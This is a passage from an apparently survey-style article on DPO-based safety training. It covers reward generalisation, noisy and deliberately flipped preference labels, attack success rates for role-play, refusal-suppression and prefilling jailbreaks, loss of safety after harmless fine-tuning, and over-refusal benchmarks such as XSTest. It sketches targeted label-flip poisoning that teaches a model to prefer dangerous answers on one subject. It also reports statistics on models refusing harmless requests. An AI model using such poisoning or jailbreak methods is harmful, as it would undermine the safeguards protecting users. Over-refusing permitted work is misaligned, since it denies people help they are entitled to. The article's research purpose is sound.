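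The other distribution shifts changed either the prompts or the answers. For new prompts, the researchers trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For new answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write the answers. The explicit reward model did better in both cases.

The difference also affected the models trained with these rewards. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO, in which a model writes new answers and a reward labels them for the next round. After two rounds, a Gemma-2B model reached a length-controlled win rate of 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one, up from 10.1% after ordinary DPO.

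Xiao and colleagues generalise from such results in their survey and rate RLHF's ability to handle unfamiliar data as strong. Newer evidence is more mixed. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward on six language models and distinguished between new wordings and new subjects:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward accuracy (%) | Implicit reward accuracy (%) |
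|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Unseen pairs from the same set | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward on new wordings, but much better when trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code. It also did worse on familiar chat data, where Lin and colleagues had found the two about equal. Together, the two studies do not support a simple ranking of the methods.

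Razin, Lin and colleagues trace the weakness to the implicit reward's reliance on the exact words of an answer. An explicit reward model scores an internal representation of the whole answer, which largely reflects its meaning. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one sentence can lower it for another that means the same. To demonstrate this, they trained models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement. Both rewards ranked the original sentences perfectly, and the explicit reward also ranked paraphrases perfectly. The implicit reward ranked only about 2% of the paraphrases correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, which means the learned preference had almost completely reversed.

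If refusals work the same way, training a model to prefer "I can't help with that" could fail to make other refusals more likely, or even make them less likely. That would fit the results of the refusal experiment. But these accuracy tests involve ranking answers that someone else wrote, and none measures how a model responds to a harmful request.

### Other languages, long conversations and tools

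The test with translated answers comes closest to testing a change of language. Razin, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate UltraFeedback answers into French and Spanish but kept the prompts in English. The result in the table combines these translations with the paraphrases, and it suggests that DPO may transfer preferences poorly between languages. However, when a user writes in French, both the prompt and the answer change language, and Lin and colleagues tested only English.

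None of the three main benchmarks goes beyond one follow-up question, so a model trained with a variant could become less cautious over a long conversation without any effect on its scores.

A model with tools can do harm through its actions, even when the request looks harmless. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used DPO to train models to refuse such disguised attacks through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software and data. One reasoning model with 14 billion parameters was trained for 90 passes through the data, but its loss settled quickly and further passes did not significantly improve refusals. The training and test attacks came from the same collection, so this result concerns how hard it is to teach refusals for tool use and doesn't show whether refusals learned in chat carry over to tools.

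### Why margins and win rates can miss the problem

During training, researchers commonly track the reward margin, which is $\beta$ times the gap, and the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. Both can be high even if the model's behaviour stays the same or gets worse. In the invented example of displacement, the margin rises from zero to 0.23 and the model ranks the pair correctly, even though the chosen answer has become less likely.

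Razin, Lin and colleagues proved that a model can learn to rank answers without learning to generate them. It can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ while the total probability of its correct answers grows by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If correct answers start with a total probability of one in 100 million, the trained model will still produce one at most about 0.02% of the time. In an experiment, models were trained to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. After training, the implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, but the models never produced a valid route.

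*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes the same problem in three attempts to use DPO to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the margin reached 1.0 and the training accuracy was close to 100%, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The developers blame a small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply. With only 16 requests, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 17%, but that would still be far below the success that the training figures suggested.

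Win rates are based on answers the model writes, so they can reveal training that makes ordinary answers worse, as they did in the summarisation experiments. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared models of the same size in those experiments, training accuracy and loss had little or no relationship with the win rate. But when displacement replaces one good answer with another on ordinary prompts, the win rate stays the same or improves. Only a count of refusals on harmful prompts would show whether the same training also makes the model comply with requests it used to refuse.

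## Robustness to noisy labels, adversarial prompts and later training

Several papers on DPO variants mention robustness in their titles, but researchers use the word for three things: a training method's tolerance of wrong preference labels, a trained model's resistance to adversarial prompts, and the persistence of safe behaviour through later training. A method might handle mislabelled pairs about holiday planning perfectly and still produce a model that explains how to make a poison when someone disguises the request.

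### Wrong labels and Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, separate two kinds of noise. Pointwise noise consists of poor answers in the SFT data, which make the reference model unreliable. Pairwise noise consists of preference pairs with reversed labels. They argue that DPO can already cope with pointwise noise if $\beta$ is small enough, and they designed a variant, Dr. DPO, to handle pairwise noise.

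Let $p = \sigma(\beta m)$ be the probability that the model gives to a pair's recorded label, where $m$ is the gap between the two log-ratios. DPO averages $-\log p$ over the pairs. Dr. DPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[p^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

With the default setting, $\beta' = 1$, this is the negative logarithm of the average probability. The change matters most for pairs that the model ranks against their labels. In DPO, $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a few such pairs can dominate the average loss. In Dr. DPO, these pairs can lower the average probability by at most their share of the data.

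Dr. DPO multiplies each pair's usual influence on training by $p^{1/\beta'}$ divided by its average, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the pair's label. If two labels have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.37, their multipliers are 1.42 and 0.58 with $\beta' = 1$, and about 2 and 0 with $\beta' = 0.1$. The method therefore treats disagreement with the model as a sign of a wrong label, and can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that is hard to learn, which could include a correctly labelled refusal.

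To test the method, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH after randomly reversing the preference labels on up to 40% of the pairs. They compared it with DPO and other variants, including cDPO, which softens every label, and rDPO, which corrects for an assumed rate of errors. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's reply over the chosen reply in the dataset.

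| Method | Accuracy, no flips (%) | Accuracy, 40% flipped (%) | Win rate, no flips (%) | Win rate, 40% flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO did best on both measures. When 40% of the labels were wrong, its accuracy fell by seven points but its win rate rose by five. Wrong labels should not improve a model, so the rise may be random variation, or the noisy training may have changed the model's style in a way that GPT-4 rated more highly. In either case, the win rate is a poor measure of how much damage the wrong labels did.

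Accuracy and the win rate don't measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, so these results don't show how the models respond to adversarial prompts. MT-Bench, on which Wu and colleagues also compared the models, doesn't measure this either.

Researchers still test label-noise methods in much the same way. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) treat each pair as correct, reversed or tied during training, and report an average win rate of 60.5% against DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) report that their method's win rate does not fall as the share of flipped labels grows from 10% to 30%. They also prove that, with only one label per pair, finding every flipped label requires preferences whose strength grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so pairs with weak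 preferences are hard to tell from mislabeled ones.

### Deliberately wrong labels

Random errors are a mild test because they weaken a preference without reversing it. If raters choose the safe answer with probability $p$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, the data favour the safe answer with probability

$$p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, this comes to 0.58. The signal is much weaker but still points in the right direction, as it does whenever $p$ is above one half and $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

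An attacker can choose which labels to flip. In a dataset of 60,000 pairs, 300 might be about poisons. Flipping only those 300 would give an overall flip rate of 0.5%, but every example about poisons would then teach the model to prefer the dangerous answer. Dr. DPO's weighting might not help, because the 300 pairs agree with one another and no longer look like errors once the model has learned them.

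*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) argues that label-flip attacks are plausible because the attacker needn't add many new pairs. One of its two defenses removes the $K$ pairs with the highest impact and trains on the rest, while the other keeps every pair but gives the high-impact ones less weight.

### Noisy labels in safety data

Resistance to wrong labels can affect safety if the labels concern safety. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset whose labels include which of two answers is safer. Starting 30% of the way through training, their variant partly reverses the loss for a few pairs whose labels strongly conflict with the model's own ranking. It also limits the influence of the pairs with the highest losses.

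They flipped up to 30% of the training labels for Pythia-2.8B. They then used two automatic classifiers, MD-Judge and Nemotron Safety Guard, to label the model's answers to 798 test prompts as safe or unsafe, and measured a win rate by having GPT-4.1 mini choose the safer of two answers.

| Method | Flipped labels | Safety win rate (%) | Unsafe by MD-Judge (%) | Unsafe by Nemotron (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
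| No preference training | – | 40.2 | 73.3 | 26.9 |
| DPO | None | 44.2 | 57.1 | 19.2 |
| DPO | 30% | 41.8 | 69.1 | 25.2 |
| Dr. DPO | None | 57.4 | 17.0 | 4.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 30% | 52.9 | 32.0 | 6.4 |
| CompassDPO | None | 59.9 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| CompassDPO | 30% | 55.1 | 22.1 | 4.1 |

The flipped labels removed about three quarters of DPO's safety gain on both classifiers. The share of answers that MD-Judge labelled unsafe rose by 12 points, but the win rate fell by only 2.4 points, even though the win-rate judge had been told to consider safety.

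Dr. DPO produced far fewer unsafe answers than DPO, even when no label errors were added. Its handling of noisy labels can apparently improve safety when the training data are about safety, although the original experiment couldn't have shown this. Some of the advantage may come from the settings, since all the methods shared one learning rate and one value of $\beta$, and ordinary DPO changed Pythia's behaviour rather little. Dr. DPO also had a higher over-refusal rate than DPO in a test on another model, so some of its safety came from refusing more requests of all kinds.

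### How to read an attack success rate

The percentages of unsafe answers above are attack success rates. An attack success rate depends heavily on the judge, the prompts and the number of attempts but, unlike a win rate, not on another model's answers.

Whether DPO appears to make a model safer can depend on which judge labels the answers. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 200 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The attack success rate, the share of answers labelled unsafe, fell from 87.5% before preference training to 41.0% after DPO according to MD-Judge, but rose from 23.5% to 28.5% according to Nemotron. The two judges' results were much closer for the safest models, and both gave Dr. DPO a rate of 2% or less.

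A measured rate near zero can also understate the risk. If a model gives no harmful answers to 200 prompts, its true rate on similar prompts could still be about 1.5%. Most tests also allow only one attempt per prompt, while a real attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

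Some "attacks" are just harmful requests in plain words, so readers can interpret an attack success rate only if the paper describes the kind of attack.

### Why DPO's loss may be poorly suited to refusals

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO's loss is a poor way to teach refusals. They consider pairs with a refusal as the chosen answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one, and simplify by treating each answer as a single choice with its own raw score $u$, which the model converts into a probability. A DPO training step then moves the model in the direction

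$$\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla u_{\mathrm{safe}} - \nabla u_{\mathrm{harm}}\big)$$

The step raises the refusal's score and lowers the harmful answer's score by the same amount, with a weight that depends only on the gap $m$. LSC-DPO is designed to keep this weight from fading, but the problem for safety is that the weight does not account for how likely the refusal is.

Suppose a refusal has a probability of 0.10 and training has widened the gap to 30, mostly by making the harmful answer less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05. DPO has almost stopped training the model to refuse, even though the model still gives that refusal only about a tenth of the time.

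Zhao and colleagues' second objection is that DPO does not stop answers outside the pair from becoming more likely, which allows likelihood displacement. This can make refusals less likely only because all answers share the same model parameters. If every answer had a separate score, each DPO step would make the refusal more likely, though by a smaller amount each time.

Their alternative, DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal), has one term for each answer:

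$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_h^{<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_s$ is the refusal, $y_h$ is the harmful answer and $y_h^{<k}$ is a short opening of the harmful answer. The first term is SFT on the refusal, except that the model also learns to refuse after a harmful answer has begun. The second term makes the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model, and its gradient shrinks as this happens. The gradient that raises the refusal's probability no longer depends on the gap, so it keeps doing so until the refusal is very likely.

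A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the words that matter most for a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "However". Zhao and colleagues find these words by comparing the probabilities that a safer model and the reference model give to each word. In the simplest setting, a word with probability 0.8 under the safer model and 0.2 under the reference model gets a weight of 4. The safer model can itself be trained with DPO, so DPO evidently teaches something useful about refusals despite its faults.

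Zhao and colleagues tested their methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They took training prompts from two collections of harmful requests and mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve general ability. They report that the methods substantially reduced attack success rates, particularly for prefilling and suffix attacks, which manipulate the text around a request, and improved resistance to attacks spread over several turns.

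DOOR changes the training data as well as the loss function, because it adds unfinished harmful answers. Its baselines include DPO with and without these answers, which is the right comparison for judging the loss function. DOOR's SFT term is not new, since ORPO and CPO already have one. In an experiment by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, adding an SFT term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals.

### A comparison in which DPO did best

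Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, got a better result for DPO. They compared it with three kinds of representation steering, which change a model's internal activity while it generates text instead of retraining it. They tested three chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and used the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF for every method.

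They then applied role-play and refusal-suppression attacks to harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT test. On average, DPO cut the success rate of role-play attacks from 41.1% to 2.7% and of refusal-suppression attacks from 28.8% to 1.7%. The best steering method lowered them to 30.8% and 19.8%, and the other two steering methods barely changed either rate.

DPO's attack success rates are so low that the judge's errors matter. An author checked the judge's verdicts on 624 answers by hand and found 98.6% correct, but the judge had called 2.3% of the safe answers harmful. Some of the attacks counted as successful against DPO may therefore be false alarms. But the attacks were fixed in advance. Guan and colleagues note that they did not test attackers who adapt their prompts to the safeguard, and such attackers would probably succeed more often.

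The two studies can both be right because Zhao and colleagues compare DPO with another loss for teaching refusals, while Guan and colleagues compare it with steering as a possible replacement. DPO can outperform two steering methods that have almost no effect and still do worse than a loss with a direct term for refusals. Guan and colleagues did not test such a loss or any other DPO variant.

The starting models and data also suited DPO. The untreated chat models already refused most plainly worded harmful requests, complying with only 2.8%. When DPO makes a harmful answer less likely in such a model, much of the probability may go to refusals, in which case the fading weight does less harm. The pairs also clearly separated safe answers from unsafe ones. When Guan and colleagues trained the smallest model on 5,000 pairs from the unfiltered dataset, refusal suppression succeeded 25.0% of the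 time, compared with 0.3% after training on the 5,406 filtered pairs. Training on all 63,094 unfiltered pairs still left a rate of 9.9%.

The tests also differed, since Zhao and colleagues included attacks over several turns and attacks that supply part of the answer, while Guan and colleagues used two single-prompt attacks. Zhao and colleagues' analysis also predicts that DPO will learn refusals inefficiently, not that it will fail to learn them. A direct test would be to train models with DPO and DOOR on the same filtered pairs and apply both sets of attacks.

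### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

Guan and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca-Cleaned, a public dataset with no harmful purpose, and repeated the attacks without redoing the safety training. The average success rate against the DPO models rose from 2.7% to 43.6% for role-play and from 1.7% to 14.9% for refusal suppression. DPO still had the lowest rates of any method, because the untreated models had also become less safe, reaching 73.5% and 39.4%.

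Results differ widely between models, which the averages do not show. The table gives attack success rates for the DPO models before and after the fine-tuning, with the untreated model for comparison.

| Model | DPO, plain requests (%) | DPO, role-play (%) | Untreated model, role-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 → 8.0 | 1.3 → 41.0 | 83.3 → 84.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 2.9 | 16.6 → 39.3 |
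| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.3 → 1.0 | 6.7 → 86.9 | 23.3 → 96.2 |

Llama kept nearly all of its protection against role-play, while the larger Qwen model lost almost all of it. The Qwen model still refused 99% of plainly worded requests, so a company that tested its fine-tuned model only with such requests would miss the loss.

Guan and colleagues do not establish why the protection disappears. One likely reason is that DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model applies only during DPO. The later fine-tuning trains the model to answer 20,000 requests and has no term that preserves refusals.

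A low attack success rate before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a low rate afterward. When Guan and colleagues applied the best steering method to an earlier layer of Llama, role-play attacks initially succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 15.3% at the original layer. After the same harmless fine-tuning, the rate was 71.2% at the earlier layer and 9.9% at the original one. This comparison concerns steering, but variants of DPO could differ in the same way, and a test before fine-tuning would not reveal the difference.

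Developers can also add protection outside the model's training. Guan and colleagues ran each answer through a separate, larger model, monitored that model's internal activity, and replaced flagged answers with refusals. For the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter DPO model, this cut the average success rate of the two attacks from 50.0% to 4.2%, while over-refusal rose from 10.8% to 12.4%.

### What would support a claim of robustness

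Authors should first state which kind of robustness they mean. Dr. DPO's experiments can support a claim of robustness to randomly flipped labels, but not a general claim of "robust alignment".

Results on noisy labels are relevant to safety only if some of the flipped pairs involve harmful requests and the paper reports attack success rates as well as win rates at each noise level. Papers should test random flips and also the case where all the wrong labels fall on one dangerous subject. Dr. DPO and CompassDPO both give less weight to pairs whose labels conflict with the model's own ranking, so it would also help to report how many correctly labelled refusals they down-weight by mistake.

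To measure resistance to adversarial prompts, a paper should report a separate success rate for each class of attack, including at least one that adapts to the model being tested. It should report the same rates for the starting model and for ordinary DPO, tuned with equal care on the same preference pairs. It should preferably use two automated judges rather than one, and people should check a sample of their verdicts, including some on the new method's answers. The paper should also report an over-refusal rate.

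Before claiming that safety persists, authors need to fine-tune the finished model on harmless data and repeat the disguised attacks, then do the same with the starting model and a DPO model. They need to test more than one model because Llama and Qwen gave different results, and several runs of each would show how much the results vary by chance. For this fine-tuning, Guan and colleagues made a single pass through 20,000 examples, which is less training than the UltraFeedback runs that most papers on DPO variants already repeat many times.

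## Refusal calibration: refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Under-refusal, the opposite of over-refusal, means answering a request that the model should have refused. Either error is easy to eliminate if the other doesn't matter, since a model can answer everything or refuse everything.

An attack success rate counts only under-refusals. It therefore can't distinguish between these two invented models, each tested on 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones:

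| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (2%) | 10 (4%) |
| B | 4 (2%) | 100 (40%) |

The two models give equally few harmful answers, but model B refuses two out of every five harmless requests. Averaging the two error rates would hide which kind of error a model makes. A model that answers 10% of harmful requests and refuses no harmless ones has the same average as a model that answers no harmful requests and refuses 10% of harmless ones, although the first is much more dangerous. Papers therefore need to report both rates.

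### How XSTest and OR-Bench work

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others concern video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The paper also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, made by changing a few words, so that a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) becomes one about killing a person. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will treat both questions the same way and get one of them wrong.

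XSTest sorts answers into three groups. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, even an inaccurate one. Full refusal includes replies that only suggest an alternative. Partial refusal combines the two, as when a model warns that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then lists ways to pass the time there. Röttger and colleagues sorted the answers by hand, with two people reading each one. The system prompts in their results are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question:

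| Model | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly (%) | Unsafe prompts fully answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, original system prompt | 59.6 | 0 |
| Llama-2-70B, no system prompt | 29.6 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, no system prompt | 1.6 | 64.0 |
| Mistral-7B, safety system prompt | 18.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 | 8.4 | 0.5 |

The safety prompt made Mistral refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, while GPT-4 rarely answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Llama-2-70B ranked fourth on the AlpacaEval leaderboard in December 2023, so a model can have a high win rate and still refuse many harmless questions. Röttger and colleagues think models over-refuse when they have learned to react to particular words, perhaps because words like "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous contexts in their safety training.

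The way refusals are counted can change the measured rates considerably. A simple program that looked for opening phrases such as "I'm sorry" put GPT-4's refusal rate on the safe prompts at 13.2%, while human readers put it at 8.4%. The program counted as a refusal, for example, an answer that began by expressing sympathy for the death of the user's hamster. For Mistral with the safety prompt, the program found refusals in 67% of the answers to unsafe prompts, while the human readers found full or partial refusals in 96.5%. As a classifier, GPT-4 was no better than the program at detecting partial refusals, and it refused to classify 11 of Mistral's most harmful answers. Both automatic methods still ranked the models in the same order as the human readers.

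XSTest's questions are short, single sentences in English. *OR-Bench* (2024) is broader, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including violence, privacy and hate. Its developers generated 2,000 harmful prompts per category, removed duplicates and rewrote each remaining prompt in five ways. The rewritten prompts that passed a moderation check became the over-refusal set, and the rest became a set of harmful prompts. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the over-refusal set. Newer models refuse fewer of these prompts, so the developers also selected about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. A 50% refusal rate on this harder set doesn't mean that a model refuses half of ordinary questions.

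### Ordinary preference training can weaken refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues saw refusals decline after DPO on harmful prompts. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found that training small models on general preference data can also reduce refusals.

The researchers started from an early version of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, after it had trained on 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a single source, such as web pages, mathematics or text about safety. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. Every copy then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO training on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They repeated SFT, DPO and testing with three random seeds. In a smaller experiment, they replaced UltraFeedback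 with about 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena.

The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell during DPO for the copies that had finished their pretraining on web text and on safety text. AdvBench and BeaverTails are collections of harmful prompts.

| Benchmark | UltraFeedback, web text | UltraFeedback, safety text | Chatbot Arena, web text | Chatbot Arena, safety text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
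| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| XSTest, unsafe half | 51.9 | 35.7 | 15.5 | 11.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

Before DPO, the web-text model refused 89.5% of the harmful prompts on average, and after training on UltraFeedback it refused about 57%. Refusals fell less with Chatbot Arena data, but that run had only a third as many training steps. The drop on AdvBench was less than a quarter of the drop on XSTest, so a safety check that used only AdvBench would have understated the loss.

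AlpacaEval 2 would barely register this loss because so few of its prompts are harmful. After DPO, the model with safety text refused about 64% of harmful prompts, seven points more than the other model, although it had refused slightly fewer before DPO. Other common checks didn't reveal this difference. The two models followed instructions about equally well, and their accuracy on unseen preference pairs was 49.3% and 50.0%.

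The order of the pretraining data mattered as well as its content. Lu and colleagues pretrained two models on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The model trained on the safety text last lost 35 points on the unsafe half of XSTest, while the other lost 51. Researchers who compare DPO variants on different starting models could therefore mistake an effect of pretraining for an effect of the loss function.

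The largest losses may not occur in fully trained models. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment starting from a version of OLMo-2-1B already trained on 4 trillion tokens. After DPO, the web-text model still refused 84.7% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, so its refusal rate can't have fallen by more than about 15 points. Ending with safety text no longer helped, probably because 500 million tokens were now a tiny fraction of the model's pretraining.

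Refusals can fall without an equal rise in harmful answers. The researchers counted refusals by searching the start of each answer for phrases such as "I cannot", and a separate classifier, WildGuard, matched 97–99% of these results. When they used WildGuard to judge whether the answers were harmful, there was at most a weak difference between the web-text and safety-text models. A small model may stop refusing without being able to give useful instructions for a crime.

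Reinforcement learning can also weaken refusals. When Lu and colleagues used it to teach the same models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the web-text model's refusal rate fell by 17 points and the safety-text model's by 6. Any further training that doesn't reinforce refusals may therefore weaken them. Lu and colleagues didn't test other DPO variants, so their results don't show whether KTO or SimPO would preserve more refusals.

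The over-refusal results make the benefit of safety text look smaller. In a separate check on OR-Bench, the safety-text model's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by 11.3 points less than the web-text model's, but its refusal rate on the hard harmless prompts also fell by 13.5 points less. It had kept a general tendency to refuse and had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With a lower learning rate, the two models' over-refusal rates were almost equal, at 51.4% and 50.4%.

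The result was better with Pythia-1B, another small model. After DPO, the version with safety text refused 69.1% of harmful prompts and the version with web text refused 59.0%, but both refused about 38% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts. Without the over-refusal test, the OLMo and Pythia results would have looked like the same improvement.

### Safety training that causes over-refusal

*STAIR* (2025) presents a method for teaching models to reason about safety before they answer. The model explores several possible lines of reasoning and rates the answers they lead to for helpfulness $H$ and safety $S$, each from −1 to 1. DPO then trains it to prefer the steps that lead to higher rewards, where the reward is

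$$R = SH + 2S = S(H+2)$$

Because $H+2$ is always positive, every answer rated safe gets a higher reward than every answer rated unsafe. Among safe answers, more helpful ones score higher. A perfectly safe and helpful answer gets 3, while a perfectly safe but unhelpful refusal gets 1. So the formula should discourage refusals of harmless requests if the safety ratings are right.

A small mistake in those ratings can reverse the preference. Suppose the model rates a helpful answer about killing a Python process at only 0.3 for safety because of the word "killing". The answer's reward is then 0.9, slightly less than the refusal's 1, so DPO would train the model to refuse. This could cause over-refusal, although nobody has shown that it happened in STAIR's training.

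In the main results, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of XSTest's harmful prompts after three rounds of training, up from 88%, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 25.6% to 38.7%. These results leave out XSTest's harmless prompts, but they include a test of privacy judgements that can reveal over-refusal. The trained model scored better on that test than the original.

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the model STAIR-DPO both for answering harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones. Across plain harmful requests and seven kinds of attack, it gave safe answers 82% of the time according to one automatic judge and 95% according to another, compared with 50% and 65% for the original Llama model. But it answered only 64.0% of XSTest's 250 harmless questions, while the original answered 93.6%.

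Cao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which scored 97.2% on the same questions, so an independent test would be useful. They also used another language model to identify refusals, but the gap between STAIR-DPO and the original model is too large for ordinary judging errors to explain easily. STAIR's win rate improved despite this gap, perhaps because few AlpacaEval 2 prompts resemble XSTest's safe questions.

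### An over-refusal check in practice

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) checked whether its safety gains came from indiscriminate refusal. The method keeps the ordinary DPO loss but trains on a selection of pairs. It represents each pair by the difference between the model's internal states for the chosen and rejected answers, and selects pairs whose differences are large and point in varied directions. In the main experiments, it selected 30,000 of 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets.

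The researchers tested every model on XSTest's 250 safe prompts and counted a partial refusal as half a refusal. The table combines those results with the average attack success rate on four benchmarks. DEITA, a competing selection method, relies on a language model's ratings.

| Training data | Gemma-3-1B, attack success (%) | Gemma-3-1B, over-refusal (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, over-refusal (%) |
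|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 38.5 | 21.8 | 25.4 | 12.8 |
| DEITA selection | 32.4 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 11.9 |
| DOG-DPO selection | 22.8 | 22.3 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| All 259,000 pairs | 25.6 | 25.0 | 2.3 | 16.3 |

On Llama, DOG-DPO cut the attack success rate by 22 points while over-refusal rose by 3 points, which is good evidence that most of the gain didn't come from refusing everything. On Gemma, DEITA and a simpler version of DOG-DPO both over-refused less than DOG-DPO, contrary to Zhang and colleagues' claim that DOG-DPO had the lowest rate of any trained method. Because they report both kinds of error for every method, readers can correct the claim and choose their own trade-off.

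A single over-refusal test may miss a problem. SDPO, another method in the same comparison, reduced attack success to zero on three benchmarks when used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But that model also refused 39% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, which imitate the style of an attack. The 3-billion-parameter SDPO model had seemed normal on XSTest, with an over-refusal rate of 15.4%. Either the model size or the prompts could explain the difference. A model may learn to answer a short question that contains an alarming word and still refuse any request that involves elaborate role-play.

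### Requests whose harm depends on context

Calling a refusal correct assumes that people agree on whether the request is harmful. Many requests are harmful only in some circumstances. For example, a worried parent, a novelist or someone planning suicide could use the same words to ask how much paracetamol is dangerous.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the people asking would use the answer to do harm. If each harmful use does damage $D$ and each legitimate use brings a benefit $B$, refusing is better when

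$$pD > (1-p)B, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{B}{B+D}$$

A developer who thinks the damage from answering a harmful asker is 99 times the benefit of answering a harmless one should refuse once more than 1% of askers have harmful intentions. For a developer who thinks the damage is only nine times the benefit, the threshold is 10%. If the share is 3%, the first should refuse and the second should answer, even though they agree about who is asking. This calculation leaves out that a blunt refusal can hurt someone at risk and that some answers are easy to find elsewhere.

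Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the right balance depends on the application. They consider some over-refusal reasonable if it makes a model much safer on harmful requests. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse questions about staging a massacre for a television show, to stop people from disguising real plans as fiction. Some refusals that XSTest counts as errors may therefore be deliberate. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details, which might be acceptable if it helps protect real people's privacy.

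A benchmark's labels reflect a policy about what models should answer. Lu and colleagues describe OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts as "safe or borderline", so refusing some of them may not be a mistake. Researchers can avoid much of the dispute over labels by reporting results separately for clear and borderline cases.

Models have options besides refusing and complying. Cao and colleagues trained their models to respond to requests about self-harm with support instead of a flat refusal. Such a reply can withhold dangerous details while still helping the person. A program that searches for "I cannot" might count the reply as compliance. Under XSTest's rules, it would be a refusal if it only offered alternatives.

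### Whether judges penalise correct refusals

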